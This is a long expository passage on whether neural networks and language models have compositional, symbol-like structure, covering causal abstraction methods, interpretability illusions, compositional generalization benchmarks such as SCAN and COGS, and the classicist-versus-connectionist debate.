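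But the two perfect scores meant different things. In the language model, the state that acted as the entailment variable could be split into one part for each word, so it was a record of the two words from which later layers could still compute the relation. In the equality network, the state for w = x could not be split into states for w and x. Geiger and colleagues regard the equality network as more symbolic because it represents the relation apart from the things related. For constituent structure, though, the language model's state is at least as interesting, since it keeps both words as separate parts. The equality network does follow a tree, but always the same one, so it provides little evidence about nesting in general.

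### When any algorithm fits

DAS uses rotations, but nothing in the idea of causal abstraction requires this. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that if the map can be any reversible function, every algorithm for a task is a causal abstraction of every network that meets five conditions. (The proof covers interventions that use values from actual inputs, as DAS does.)

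- The possible inputs are countable, as texts are.
- Different inputs produce different states in every layer.
- In every layer, each possible output has some state that leads to it.
- The network has room for the algorithm's variables in the right order.
- The network solves the task.

Most of these conditions are easy to satisfy, at least approximately. The second and third cause most of the problem. If every input leaves a unique state, a complicated enough map can identify the input and compute whatever the algorithm would have computed. After a swap, it can pick a state that makes the network give the required answer. All the structure is then in the map, and the network contributes little more than a code number for each input, much like the numbered list in which "John loves Mary" is sentence 17.

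Sutter and colleagues also tried this in practice, using small reversible neural networks as maps. On the equality task, rotations worked much worse in the network's third layer than in earlier ones, but this difference disappeared with the more powerful maps. Their most powerful map still reached more than 80% on this task when they used untrained networks with random weights.

The language models were tested on continuing a text in which Juana and Kristi find something and Kristi gives it to someone, where the right answer is "Juana". The algorithm had one variable, which recorded the order of the names. Non-linear maps aligned it perfectly with untrained Pythia models of every size tested, from 31 to 410 million parameters. The theorem doesn't cover these models, because they can't do the task. The perfect score therefore can't show how the models do it, so the map must have learned to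 do the task itself.

Decades ago, Hilary Putnam and John Searle made triviality arguments, claiming that on a naive account of implementation, nearly every physical system implements every computation. For example, a rock warming in the sun passes through a series of states, which can be labeled to match the steps of any program. David Chalmers replied that a system must have separate parts whose causal relations match the program's, including what would have happened if a part had been in a different state. Labeling the rock's states doesn't guarantee this. But causal abstraction already includes such requirements, and *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) describes the new theorem as an even stronger triviality argument.

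They give a small example of how this can happen. Suppose a circuit for the equality task computes whether the first pair matches (d₁) and computes the final answer (d₂) directly from all four inputs. It never separately computes whether the second pair matches, but this can always be recovered, because the second pair matches exactly when d₁ and d₂ are equal. If we redescribe the circuit with a variable for whether the second pair matches, it implements the algorithm that checks each pair and then compares the results. But changing one variable in the new description can require changing several parts of the circuit at once.

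If that were enough for implementation in Fodor and Pylyshyn's sense, their dilemma would lose its point, because almost any network that solved a task would "merely implement" a symbol system for it, including networks they wanted to contrast with symbol systems.

One reply is to allow only linear maps, such as rotations. A later layer can easily undo a rotation, and a rotation is too simple to do much of the task itself. The experiments give this some support. During the largest Pythia model's training, the scores of linear maps rose roughly in step with the model's own ability, while the most powerful non-linear map scored nearly perfectly from the start. However, linear maps sometimes scored higher than the model, so they may also learn a little of the task. Linear maps could also miss real structure. Geiger, Harding and Icard mention small recurrent networks that store a symbol's identity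 in a vector's direction and its position in the vector's size, which no rotation can separate, but they knew of no such case in a large pretrained language model. Sutter and colleagues share the intuition that linear maps are more trustworthy, but say they can't justify it formally.

Geiger, Harding and Icard give a different reply. They accept that a network may implement an algorithm in a minimal sense under a very strange map, but deny that this explains much. A good explanation should predict what the network does in new cases. Someone who has found the variable for "the first pair matches" using shapes should be able to predict what the network does with arrows. Strange maps do badly at this. When Sutter and colleagues tested a non-linear map on names that were not in its training data, it failed, although it had done well on new sentences with familiar names. An ordinary test set would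 have missed this failure, so the test has to include new fillers or new combinations.

### Pathways that are normally silent

Even a linear intervention can mislead. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) shows this with a network that outputs its input x. Its three hidden units, h₁, h₂ and h₃, have activations (x, 0, x), and its output is 2h₂ + h₃, so h₃ carries x to the output. The unit h₁ has no effect on the output, and h₂ could affect it but is always 0.

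Now we take the direction that weights h₁ and h₂ equally, and replace the state's component along it for an input of 1 with the component for an input of 5. The state changes from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1), and the output becomes 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. The network behaves as if this direction stored the input, but only because the swap converted a difference in h₁, which does not affect the output, into activity in h₂, which is normally inactive.

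They found what looks like the same thing in GPT-2, on a task like the one with Juana and Kristi. DAS found a direction in one block of ordinary units that seemed to carry the order of the names. Swapping along it cut the model's preference for the right name by 46.7%. Yet swapping the block's entire activations slightly increased that preference. When the researchers removed the part of the direction that can't affect the output, swapping along the rest cut the preference by only 13.5%. In contrast, swapping along a direction in the residual stream reversed the model's average preference, both before and after they removed the corresponding part.

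Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), who developed DAS, disputed this in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*. They showed that the removal test also rejects h₃ in the toy network, which everybody agrees carries the signal. The swap moves the output from 1 to only 1.8, instead of 5, when the inert part of that direction is removed. They add that the suspicious direction in GPT-2 changed the model's actual answer only 4.2% of the time, which they would count as finding nothing.

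They are right that the removal test is unreliable and that the low score was a warning, but the result for the whole block is harder to dismiss. If swapping everything in a block doesn't transfer the order of the names, it is odd to say that one direction within the block carries that information. Another direction might normally cancel that one out, but Makelov and colleagues think this is unlikely to be the usual explanation.

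The problem is more general than this dispute. Suppose a network's natural states fill a circle of radius 1, and an intervention combines the first coordinate of (1, 0) with the second coordinate of (0, 1). The result, (1, 1), lies outside the circle. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) found that three common methods, including the one Feng and Steinhardt used to swap binding tags, produce unnatural states in real models.

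Unnatural states are harmless if later layers ignore what is unnatural about them. But Grant and colleagues also built a small network in which adding the average difference between two classes changed the answer. In some cases, the answer changed only because this activated a unit that no natural input activates. Penalizing DAS for producing unnatural states reduced the problem without lowering its accuracy, but can't guarantee that the method avoids every pathway that natural inputs leave inactive. Grant and colleagues don't claim that earlier findings are wrong. The result for the binding tags is probably not an artifact of unnatural states, because swapping both sets of tags restored the original answers, and an artifact would have required two abnormal effects to cancel out.

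### A grid without a map

A third error is to overinterpret a real mechanism. Park and colleagues reported an apparently impressive case in 2025. They arranged 16 ordinary words, such as "apple" and "bird", on a four-by-four grid and gave language models long random walks across it, so that each word in the text was a neighbour of the one before. The models never saw the grid, but they learned to continue the walk with legal moves. When the researchers plotted the models' average vector for each word, the words formed a grid. Park and colleagues concluded that the models had reorganized their representations to match the grid, and that this enabled them to do the task.

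Other researchers repeated the experiment with Llama-3.1-8B and found a simpler explanation, an *induction circuit*. One kind of attention head copies information about the previous token into the current one. Another finds earlier occurrences of the current token and predicts the token that followed. If "bird" has followed "apple" before, the two must be neighbours, so "bird" is a legal continuation whenever "apple" appears again. The model can therefore predict legal continuations from word pairs that have already appeared, without representing a map.

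When the researchers disabled 32 heads of the second kind, the model became much worse at the task, but the grid was still there in its vectors, so the grid isn't what makes the model good at the task. Disabling heads of the first kind damaged both the grid and the model's performance. This suggests that the grid is a side effect of copying, since each word's vector picks up a trace of the word before it, which is always a neighbour. To test whether copying alone could produce a grid, the researchers gave the 16 words random vectors and mixed each one with its neighbours' vectors once, and a grid appeared. Their account is incomplete, because real attention heads transform what they copy and the model's grid emerges only after a long stretch of text. But the experiments do show that an orderly geometry isn't good evidence that a model uses the structure.

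The same caution applies to the board-like geometry of the squares in OthelloGPT, although there Lee and colleagues' edits also changed the model's moves.

Ruling out a simpler mechanism requires cases where it predicts something different. The A B A patterns that Yang and colleagues used provide such cases. In the prompt that ends "ks ^ ixe ^", the right answer is "ks". An ordinary induction circuit would predict whatever had followed "^" earlier, and "ks" never had. So the model must be doing something more abstract, even if it is only copying by position.

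### Testing what a system does and why

In *Unit Testing for Concepts in Neural Networks*, Lovering and Pavlick (2022) propose asking what a network does and why, rather than whether it stores vectors or explicit symbols. They wrote four tests, based on Fodor's later theory of concepts, that a symbolic system would pass by construction. The tests use pictures with 18 made-up names, one for each combination of three shapes, three layouts and two kinds of edge. A "dax", for instance, is a horizontal row of smooth-edged ovals. They tested five image networks, three of which were pretrained on large collections of other images.

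1. *Does the name depend on the right features?* Changing the shape in a picture should change its name accordingly. The networks were right about 98% of the time.
2. *Is a concept the same in every combination?* A probe that has learned "horizontal" from some names should recognize it in others. Probes that had seen only one name per concept were right about 75% of the time, and probes that had seen more variety did better.
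3. *Can one remove a part and leave the rest?* After the researchers deleted the layout from a vector, probes could usually still read the shape and the edge.
4. *Do the parts cause the answer?* Deleting the layout should leave the system unable to distinguish names that differ only in layout. All five networks failed, because the system could still distinguish them.

The last two results illustrate why a readable part may not be a constituent. The vectors contained a separable code for layout, but the answer depended on something else. Lovering and Pavlick suggest that a network might represent each whole combination by its own symbol, alongside the symbols for its parts. In that case the network would not use the symbols for the parts, and the symbol for the whole would resemble the "A&B" node in Fodor and Pylyshyn's toy network. But the deletion method may also be at fault. It removed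 only the most prominent linear trace of each concept, and applying it repeatedly damaged the other concepts too.

This approach is useful because it avoids the dispute over whether a vector literally contains its parts. It still has the problem of powerful maps, because each test measures the network together with the researcher's probes and deletion tools. A powerful enough probe could pass the second test on its own, which is one reason to keep probes simple. The tests are also easier to pass than the original argument requires. Order makes no difference to whether something is oval and horizontal, so a network could pass all four tests and still fail to distinguish "John loves Mary" from "Mary loves John".

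### How the main findings hold up

The objection of Sutter and colleagues applies most directly when researchers train a map to produce the answers that their algorithm predicts. Several of the main findings about roles, binding and rules don't depend on such training:

| Finding | How the researchers chose what to change | New cases | Other checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Words in roles (McCoy and colleagues) | Fitted a TPR to the network's vectors | Withheld pairs, except in arithmetic | Artificial networks with known codes; grammar against word order |
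| Squares and their states (Lee and colleagues) | Fitted a TPR probe to the state of the board | No withheld pairs | A random code, which the probe fitted equally well |
| Binding tags (Feng and Steinhardt) | Subtracted averages | Tags from other tasks | Random vectors; swapping both sets of tags |
| Pointers (Prakash and colleagues) | Swapped whole vectors | Other language models | A predicted answer that was wrong for both stories |
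| A B A patterns (Yang and colleagues) | Swapped the outputs of whole attention heads | A probe tested on new tokens | A predicted answer that was wrong for both prompts |
| Contexts such as paintings and beliefs (Steele and colleagues) | Trained directions to change the answer | Other kinds of context | Random directions |

McCoy and colleagues fitted their tensor product representations (TPRs) to reproduce a network's vectors, not its answers. The TPRs therefore could not have learned the task, so when GPT-OSS responded correctly to an edit, that ability must have come from GPT-OSS. Withholding some pairs from the fit guards against the remaining danger, that the TPRs are only a lookup table. The Othello result is weaker on this point.

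Silent pathways are unlikely to explain the evidence for pointers, because the model itself had produced each swapped vector. The surrounding text was different, so the combination could still be unusual, but an abnormal pathway would probably not produce exactly the wrong answer a pointer predicts.

Steele and colleagues trained their directions on the model's answers, which raises the objection that the trained map, rather than the model, accounts for their results. They reply that the map is linear, that random directions do much worse, and that directions merely overfitted to paintings wouldn't be expected to work on beliefs. This is a reasonable defence, though it doesn't settle what the shared directions represent. Boguraev and colleagues can make a similar defence, because the directions they trained on English sentences also worked on other constructions.

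## Do failures to generalize show that the structure is missing?

Some networks trained on sentences where "hedgehog" appears only as the subject often make mistakes when it appears as the object. McCoy and colleagues bring up this result because it seems to conflict with their finding that networks build representations from reusable fillers and roles. A system with classical structure shouldn't have this difficulty. If it can represent "The hedgehog ate the cake", it has a symbol for the hedgehog and a way of representing grammatical objects. It needs nothing more to represent "The girl saw the hedgehog", since its operations don't depend on which noun fills the role. So the failure suggests that the network has no reusable part for the hedgehog, or no operation that works on every noun.

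How much a failure counts against the structure depends on what the network saw in training. *Behavioural vs. Representational Systematicity in End-to-End Models* (Vegner, de Souza and colleagues, 2025) uses levels of systematicity that Robert Hadley proposed in 1994. A weakly systematic system can handle new combinations of words, as long as each word stays in positions it has occupied before. A strongly systematic system can also handle words in new positions, including positions inside embedded clauses. A network with an unrelated code for every word in every position could be weakly systematic, because training would have given it every code it needed. But it would have no code for hedgehog-as-object, so the hedgehog test can expose the kind of primitives that Fodor and Pylyshyn objected to.

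### From SCAN to language models

Brenden Lake and Marco Baroni introduced the best-known test of this kind, SCAN, in 2018. The network has to translate commands into actions, such as "walk twice" into WALK WALK. A small grammar builds all 20,910 commands from 13 words. In one version, the training data contain "jump" only by itself, and the network is tested on commands like "jump twice". The hedgehog example comes from COGS, a 2020 test in which networks translate English sentences into logical formulas. According to *Representational Homomorphism Predicts and Improves Compositional Generalization In Transformer Language Model* (2026), early networks failed badly on SCAN's new combinations. On COGS, transformers scored 96% to 99% on sentences like those in training, but only 16% to 35% on new kinds.

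Large language models now mostly succeed on SCAN. *ORDER* (2026), which introduces a benchmark set in a fictitious world, says this is because SCAN's rules appear in the models' training text. If so, their success is weak evidence that they can combine words in ways they haven't seen.

Smaller models have trouble even with this advantage. Fu and Liu (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for Compositional Generalization with Outcome-Level Optimization*, fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B on several such tests. The models got 81% to 84% of COGS right, and 69% to 79% of the SCAN commands that test "turn left" in new combinations. When SCAN required longer sequences of actions than any in training, they got 12% and 18% right after ordinary fine-tuning, and at best 23% after reinforcement learning, which rewarded them for complete answers.

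In *On the Emergence and Test-Time Use of Structural Information*, Chen, Miller and colleagues (2026) trained Llama3-8B to transform sentences, for example into passives or questions, and to carry out certain pairs of transformations in a row. The model had limited success with pairs it hadn't been trained on, though it did better when the researchers supplied the result of the first step. All these models are small by the standards of 2026, and Chen and colleagues generated only about 500 examples for each pair. The results show that pretraining on a lot of text doesn't guarantee this kind of generalization, but they are weak evidence about what the strongest models can do.

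### Training a network to compose

Lake and Baroni (2023), in *Human-like systematic generalization through a meta-learning neural network*, said they had met Fodor and Pylyshyn's challenge with an ordinary transformer and a special kind of training. They trained a small network on 100,000 problems, or episodes, each with its own invented language. In each episode, the network is given some phrases with their translations into coloured circles and has to translate a new phrase. For example, if "dax" means red, "wif" means green and "dax fep" means red red red, then "wif fep" should mean green green green. The words mean something else in the next episode, so the network can't store their meanings in its weights and has to infer them from the examples.

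Lake and Baroni tested the network and 25 people on one such language. The people answered 80.7% of the questions correctly. The network answered 82.4% correctly when the researchers sampled from its possible answers. When they always took the most probable answer instead, the best training run got every question right.

They adapted the method to SCAN and COGS by switching the meanings of words around between episodes. The error rates were

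| Test | Ordinary training | Meta-learning |
|---|---|---|
| "Jump" in new commands (SCAN) | 99.27% | 0.22% |
| New combinations with "around right" (SCAN) | 51.13% | 0.04% |
| New combinations with "opposite right" (SCAN) | 100.00% | 0.06% |
| Words in new uses (COGS) | 6.08% | 0.87% |

The networks in both columns had the same transformer architecture, so the failure on "jump" doesn't show that transformers can't treat it like any other verb. Even with ordinary training, the network got about 94% of the COGS items right. But the network trained with meta-learning still got every item wrong when SCAN required longer sequences or COGS required new sentence structures.

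Woydt, Wüst and colleagues (2025), in *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Legacy*, question how new Lake and Baroni's 200 validation episodes were. The grammars in these episodes didn't appear in training. But when Woydt and colleagues ignored which invented word stood for which operation, they found that 179 of the 200 episodes used a combination of operations already seen in training. The network might have memorized these combinations and only worked out which word went with which operation. This weakens the evidence that it can handle new sets of rules. The overlap matters less for the comparison with people, because Lake and Baroni made sure that no training grammar matched the language used in that comparison, even after swapping words and colours.

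Woydt and colleagues also ran the network ten times on every question in the test episodes. In the three worst episodes, it was right 41%, 52% and 54% of the time. In the worst one, "fep" meant "twice" and "gazzer" meant "thrice", but the network often treated "fep" as if it meant "thrice" too. It also had trouble parsing phrases of the form "A before B twice", which can mean A before (B twice) or (A before B) twice. An example with "thrice" pointed to the first reading. The network's mistakes seemed to fit one reading in some cases and the other in others, so it didn't seem to be following even a wrong rule consistently.

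However, these were the three worst of 200 episodes, and the network seems to be the version that Lake and Baroni trained partly on wrong answers so that it would imitate human mistakes. Some of its inconsistency may come from that training.

Goodale and Mascarenhas (2026), in *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Systematicity Challenge Still Stands*, avoid this problem by testing the version trained only on correct answers. They kept the examples from the language that people had learned, generated 100 new phrases to translate, and tested each phrase with every assignment of words to colours. The network translated 51 phrases correctly under every assignment and 25 incorrectly under every assignment.

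One phrase the network often got wrong was "A surround B after B thrice". "A surround B" means A B A, and "after" puts the second part first, so the answer is B B B A B A. The network could handle the same phrase with B in place of A, but it got this one right only 46% of the time. Its accuracy was 62% when B was green and 16% when B was yellow. Shuffling the examples raised the average to 64%, but yellow remained the hardest.

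This failure is good evidence against the third requirement, that operations respond to structure and not to content, because changing green to yellow leaves the structure the same. The failure is also unexpected given the position-based circuit that Tang and colleagues traced in a similar network. Either this network works differently, or something else interferes with its circuit.

### Systematic behaviour and systematic representations

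All these tests measure behaviour, whereas Fodor and Pylyshyn's argument was about representations. Vegner and colleagues think researchers often confuse the two. A system can behave systematically without having systematic representations, or the reverse.

Goodale and Mascarenhas imagine minds whose language has exactly four sentences, aRa, aRb, bRa and bRb. Such a mind could store the sentences as a list of four unstructured items. It could then use all four, but the list wouldn't explain why every mind of this kind has all four sentences rather than only three. Real tests are much larger, but models can sometimes pass them by shortcuts too. Vegner and colleagues cite an argument from 2018 that simple modelling tricks, without structured representations, are enough to do well on the SCAN benchmark.

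A network could have well-structured representations but pass them to a component that handles them badly. The transformer that Exoo and colleagues trained to add had a similar problem earlier in its processing. Its adder worked for every number, but for thousands of training steps, one variable's value didn't reach the adder when it appeared in an unfamiliar position. Anyone who looked only at the transformer's answers to those problems might have concluded that it had no general way of adding.

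A failure to generalize shows that some part of the process between input and output isn't systematic, but it doesn't show which part. If a network fails on sentences with "hedgehog" as the object, a researcher could check whether its vector for the hedgehog in that role is abnormal, or whether the vector is normal and a later component uses it incorrectly.

### A regular code for familiar cases

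McCoy and colleagues suggest that networks may develop compositional representations only for combinations that appeared in training. Their thought experiment uses word2vec, a 2013 system whose architecture is just a lookup table with a vector for each word in its vocabulary. The vectors fit the analogy king − man + woman ≈ queen. The architecture doesn't require this relationship, which arises because training adjusted each vector to fit how people use the word. If "queen" had never occurred in the training text, its vector would not have been adjusted, and the result of king − man + woman would not be close to it.

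In the same way, a network's vectors for the girl as object and the cake as object could fit a tensor product representation, while its vector for the hedgehog as object doesn't. The tests with hidden pairs can't rule this out, because the networks themselves had seen such combinations in training.

This would reconcile the two sets of findings, but it concedes a lot to Fodor and Pylyshyn. The vector for "queen" is close to the sum, but word2vec doesn't compute it by addition. The formula describes the vectors that training happened to produce, and the system can't use it to produce new ones. A network like this could meet the second requirement for every familiar combination, with each part making the same contribution in different positions, and still be systematic only by accident.

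It is unclear how well the analogy fits a transformer, and McCoy and colleagues leave this to future work. A transformer starts from the same vector for "hedgehog" wherever the word appears and applies the same weights at every position, so it is less able than a lookup table to treat the hedgehog as a special case. The transformer that learned to add and the one that learned to follow chains of variables both handled pairings that were missing from their training data, so in these cases the regularity can't just be a pattern among familiar vectors.

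### People make mistakes too

Networks may have the competence to generalize and sometimes fail to use it, as people do. The people in Lake and Baroni's experiment got about a fifth of the questions wrong, but nobody concludes that their thoughts lack constituents. The distinction between competence and performance allows for such mistakes. Goodale and Mascarenhas give the example of someone who reacts oddly to "Ann introduced Bill to Claire" because of an unpleasant experience with a Bill.

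This reply is good when the error comes from something other than the method itself. For example, language models' codes for positions in the middle of a long list are imprecise, and a model that confuses two neighbouring items for this reason may still be following the right method. Some failures on long SCAN commands look similar, since a few slips are enough to make a long answer wrong. After reinforcement learning, Llama's answers had the right pattern at 92% of positions, but only 23% of the answers were completely correct.

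But if these were only random slips, trying again should often help. Fu and Liu let the models try each command ten times. With ordinary fine-tuning, the share of commands that Llama got right at least once rose from 11% to 24%, so some of its failures were probably slips. With reinforcement learning, the share barely rose, also ending at 24%. For the remaining three quarters of commands, the model probably doesn't have a procedure that works at those lengths.

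Other failures are even harder to explain by limited resources. The network that Goodale and Mascarenhas tested could learn a word that repeats a colour two to eight times, the range used in its training, but not one that repeats it nine times or gives it just once. Giving a colour once can't take more memory than giving it twice. When they trained a new network without any rules of length four, it couldn't reliably learn to repeat something four times, although its training included both shorter and longer rules.

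The form of the mistakes also matters. About a quarter of people's errors came from translating each word into exactly one colour, as if no word were an instruction, which is a general rule but the wrong one. Woydt and colleagues argue that erratic mistakes are a worse sign than consistent ones, which seems right, since a consistent mistake can still show sensitivity to structure. However, nobody has given people the new phrases on which the network failed. Goodale and Mascarenhas strongly doubt that people would fail in the same way, but admit it is possible.

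Anyone who calls a network's failure a performance error also needs some evidence, from something other than the failed test, that the network has the competence. Interpretability can provide that evidence, as it did for the adder. No one has yet used it to do so for the network that does worse on yellow than on green.

### Does anything guarantee systematicity?

Even a network that passed every test might not satisfy Fodor and McLaughlin, who wanted to know why it *had* to be systematic. In *How Psychological Learning Paradigms Shaped and Constrained Artificial Intelligence*, Eponon, Batyrshin and colleagues (2026) quote Fodor and McLaughlin's complaint that connectionist theory is "absolutely indifferent" to whether a network can represent both "John loves Mary" and "Mary loves John" or only one of them.

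Kenneth Aizawa objects that classical theory doesn't guarantee systematicity either, because a classical program can have the same gap. Eponon and colleagues recount his comparison with astronomy. Mercury and Venus never appear on the opposite side of the sky from the Sun. Ptolemy, who put the Earth at the centre, could explain this only by adding an assumption that tied the two planets' motion to the Sun's. In Copernicus's system it follows from the basic theory, because both planets circle the Sun inside the Earth's orbit. Aizawa thinks a theory should explain systematicity in the Copernican way, without an added assumption. In *The Systematicity of Inference* (2003), he concludes that classicism and connectionism both depend on arbitrary extra hypotheses.

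Allowing sentences to nest doesn't solve this problem. If a grammar can put "not" in front of any sentence, anyone who can represent "John loves Mary" can also represent its negation, but not necessarily "Mary loves John".

Goodale and Mascarenhas reply that classical systems are systematic *by default*. To exclude "Mary loves John", a designer would have to divide the names into those that can come first and those that can't, which makes the grammar more complicated. Creating such a gap takes extra work in a classical system, but not in a network. Hadley objected in *Explaining Systematicity* that many accepted scientific explanations couldn't meet Aizawa's standard. Both replies seem reasonable, and together they suggest that a theory need only explain why systems of a certain kind tend to be systematic, even if it is possible to build one that isn't.

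Training might then supply what the architecture lacks. Lake and Baroni say that their network's systematicity comes from the data and isn't inherent in its architecture. Eponon and colleagues regard meta-learning as another correction to a theory indifferent to systematicity, like Ptolemy's extra assumption. That criticism would be fair if we knew only that training happened to work. But Exoo and colleagues can explain why training led their transformer to reuse its adder, so nobody has to assume separately that the abilities to compute b + 19 and 17 + 19 will occur together.

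Meta-learning has no such account yet, and its results depend heavily on the training data. Lake and Baroni acknowledge that their method doesn't automatically extend to kinds of generalization that the network wasn't trained on. Their training set contained more short rules than long ones. When Goodale and Mascarenhas trained a network on an equal mix of lengths, it struggled to generalize at all, so the meta-learning explanation seems rather ad hoc.

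Some architectures also seem to acquire systematicity more readily than others, even if none guarantees it. In *The Learnability of Model-Theoretic Interpretation Functions in Artificial Neural Networks*, Brasoveanu and Dotlacil (2026) trained 140 networks of seven designs to work out what sentences mean. Networks of similar capacity did about equally well on the easy tests. On the hardest test, recurrent networks with gates, which control what the network keeps and overwrites, clearly beat transformers.

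People may not be perfectly systematic either. In *Some theoretical and empirical background to Fodor's systematicity arguments* (2020), Aizawa points out that Fodor and Pylyshyn themselves were unsure how systematic natural languages are. He suggests that the real challenge is to explain why thought is *as systematic as it is*. For a trained network, an answer would need to identify a shared mechanism and explain why training tends to produce it. Researchers come close to having both for the small transformer that adds. They have evidence of some shared mechanisms in large language models, but can explain much less about why training should produce them.

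## Is an approximately symbolic network a classical system?

Suppose a trained network combines reusable fillers with roles, links values to variables and applies some operations regardless of the fillers, but does so slightly inexactly. Fodor and Pylyshyn's dilemma has no obvious place for such a network, because it covers only networks that lack structured representations and networks that implement a symbol system. McCoy and colleagues distinguish three positions. Implementationalists think a successful network implements a symbol system. Eliminativists think theories of the mind can do without symbols. Limitivists think the symbols are real but networks only approximate them.

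The dispute is about whether networks have structure, but also about how exact that structure is and whether anything else in the network matters to psychology. Chater and Oaksford (1990), in *Autonomy, implementation and cognitive architecture*, had already objected that the existence of structure couldn't be the main disagreement, since connectionists had tried many times to represent structure in networks.

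### Carrying out a symbol system

Fodor, Pylyshyn and Gary Marcus are the best-known implementationalists. They argue that classical structure best explains why thought is systematic, so a systematic network probably has a classical system inside it. Psychologists could then ignore the rest of the network, as a programmer can ignore the voltages in a chip. On this view, it is unsurprising that interpretability researchers found fillers, roles and variables in networks that handle language well.

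In *Neural Hardware for the Language of Thought* (2025), the philosopher Gualtiero Piccinini objects to the form of this argument. Its premises are that a classical system can explain some ability and that one kind of network can't, and its conclusion is that the mind is probably classical. But ruling out one kind of network leaves many others. Piccinini thinks we can't tell from behaviour which of them is in the brain, and that we can only find out by examining brains.

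A blog post, *Classicism, Connectionistm, and The Harmonic Mind*, also complains that classicists have given few if any details of how a brain would implement symbols. Researchers can now supply some of these details for artificial networks, and a classicist might not have predicted them. For example, language models look up an item in a list by several mechanisms at once, and one of these becomes imprecise in the middle of the list.

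Goodale and Mascarenhas defend a version of implementationalism that requires much less of the network. Even if their imagined minds stored all four sentences as a plain list, which would probably be the most efficient way, they think we would still need a symbolic theory to explain what those minds have in common.

If each mind contains only a list of sentences, a grammar describes the pattern in the list but doesn't identify what put the sentences there. Fodor and Pylyshyn made the stronger claim that constituents have physical effects. The findings about fillers and roles bear on that claim, but not on a view that would count a list as an acceptable implementation.

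### What is "mere" about an implementation?

The objection to a network that merely implements a symbol system is that it adds nothing to the theory of thought. In *From Frege to chatGPT*, Jacob Russin and colleagues say they think this objection is fair for some systems, in which researchers deliberately build symbolic components into a network and use the neural part for inputs such as images. Any compositional ability these systems have comes from those components. Researchers don't build such components into ordinary language models.

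Training might still produce a classical system without anyone intending it. Russin and colleagues accept this, but they object that Fodor and Pylyshyn go from "could be" to "must be". That inference would hold if any system that behaves compositionally counted as classical, but calling a network classical would then only redescribe its behaviour, which classical theory was supposed to explain by a mechanism. One could also argue that there are so few ways to behave compositionally that a network is bound to find the classical one. But there may be ways that people have failed to imagine, and even if there are only a few, a network could use a nonclassical one.

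David Chalmers thought Fodor and Pylyshyn's dilemma proved too much. They argue that networks can't be systematic because of some of their basic features, yet they agree that a network can implement a classical system. Such a network has those features too, so their argument implies that a classical system implemented in a network isn't systematic. They could reply that they meant only networks whose representations lack constituents, but then nobody can apply the argument to a trained network without first checking whether its representations have constituents.

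Russin and colleagues add that an implementation can be informative, because a network might reproduce part of a classical theory and depart from the rest in ways that lead psychologists to revise it. Whether such a network still counts as an implementation depends on what it is supposed to implement. *Connectionist Languages of Thought* distinguishes implementing a language of thought, meaning some system of language-like mental representations, from implementing a particular version that someone had already proposed. Fodor's position required only that the network implement some language of thought.

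An experiment by Loo, Pavlick and Feiman (2025), in *LLMs model how humans induce logically structured rules*, shows why the distinction matters. They gave language models a task psychologists had used with people. The learner sees sets of objects that vary in size, colour and shape, gets feedback after each set, and has to work out what a made-up word such as "wudsy" means. It might mean "blue or small, but not both", or "the only medium-sized object in its set". The best existing models of how people do this were Bayesian programs that start with logical operators such as "and" and "not". The language models matched people's behaviour at least as well, and their predictions about what kind of rule a learner infers differed from those of the Bayesian models.

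Loo and colleagues conclude that the language models are unlikely to be mere implementations of the Bayesian programs. That seems right, but the models could still implement some other symbol system. Loo and colleagues describe several ways a network's learned operators might differ from those of textbook logic. The operators might perform only some of the functions of "and" or "not", or work only on a limited range of inputs. A symbol system could have operators like that. But the operators might also give different results depending on the content they combine with, which would violate the third requirement, that operations respond to structure and not to content.

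### Doing without symbols

The eliminativist tradition goes back to David Rumelhart and James McClelland. In 2010 McClelland and colleagues described symbolic theories as "occasionally useful but often misleading". Language models have strengthened their case. People once took the ability to use language, do mathematics and write code as evidence of symbols, and language models now do all three without built-in symbols. If a description in terms of units, weights and attention heads can explain these abilities, it isn't obvious what symbols add.

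Symbols can be present in a network even if nobody built them in, which is a difficulty for eliminativists. McCoy and colleagues' edits to fillers and roles in GPT-OSS worked 90.3% of the time on average, which would be strange if fillers and roles were only a loose summary of what the network does. An eliminativist can reply that we could predict the same results from a complete description of the units. But that is no reason to deny that the network has symbols, just as a laptop still has files even though we could predict everything its word processor does from a complete description of its circuits.

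In *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?*, Griffiths, Lake and colleagues (2025) take a more moderate view. They use the neuroscientist David Marr's distinction between the *computational* level, which concerns what problem a system solves and what an ideal solution would be, and the *algorithmic* level, which concerns the representations and steps the system uses to solve it. Similarly, one can study bird flight through aerodynamics or through feathers and muscles. Griffiths and colleagues think that symbols belong at the computational level and that networks increasingly explain how minds approximate the ideal solution. They point out that these networks learned from the products of symbolic systems, such as language, code and mathematics, so a symbolic description of the problem is hard to avoid.

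This wouldn't satisfy Fodor, whose claim was about the algorithmic level. A network could solve a symbolic problem without having symbols, just as a person can catch a ball without representing the equations that describe its path. Griffiths and colleagues say anyone who wants symbols at the algorithmic level needs new kinds of evidence, or a better understanding of how networks produce their behaviour. McCoy, who worked on that paper, and his co-authors on the 2026 study now think they have such evidence. They say symbols are important in a network's internal processing as well as in its training.

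### Symbols in the limit

McCoy and colleagues are limitivists, following Smolensky's *On the proper treatment of connectionism* (1988). Smolensky's networks work by satisfying many soft constraints at once. Roughly, a soft constraint is a condition that if one unit is active, another should be too. Each constraint has a numerical strength, so stronger constraints can outweigh weaker ones. Under ideal conditions, the result may be exactly what a hard rule would give. Otherwise it may deviate, because the network doesn't use the rule to produce it.

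This changes the usual distinction between competence and performance. Classicists hold that people have the rules and that mistakes come from something else, such as limited memory. Smolensky holds that the same process produces both the regular behaviour and the exceptions, and that the rules describe the competence accurately but don't cause the behaviour.

Smolensky compared symbolic theories to classical mechanics and connectionist theories to quantum mechanics. Critics replied that classical mechanics is false, so by his own comparison symbolic theories are false too, and he should be an eliminativist. That doesn't follow, because a theory that is false in its details can still be right about what exists. Physicists gave up classical mechanics, for example, without concluding that there are no billiard balls.

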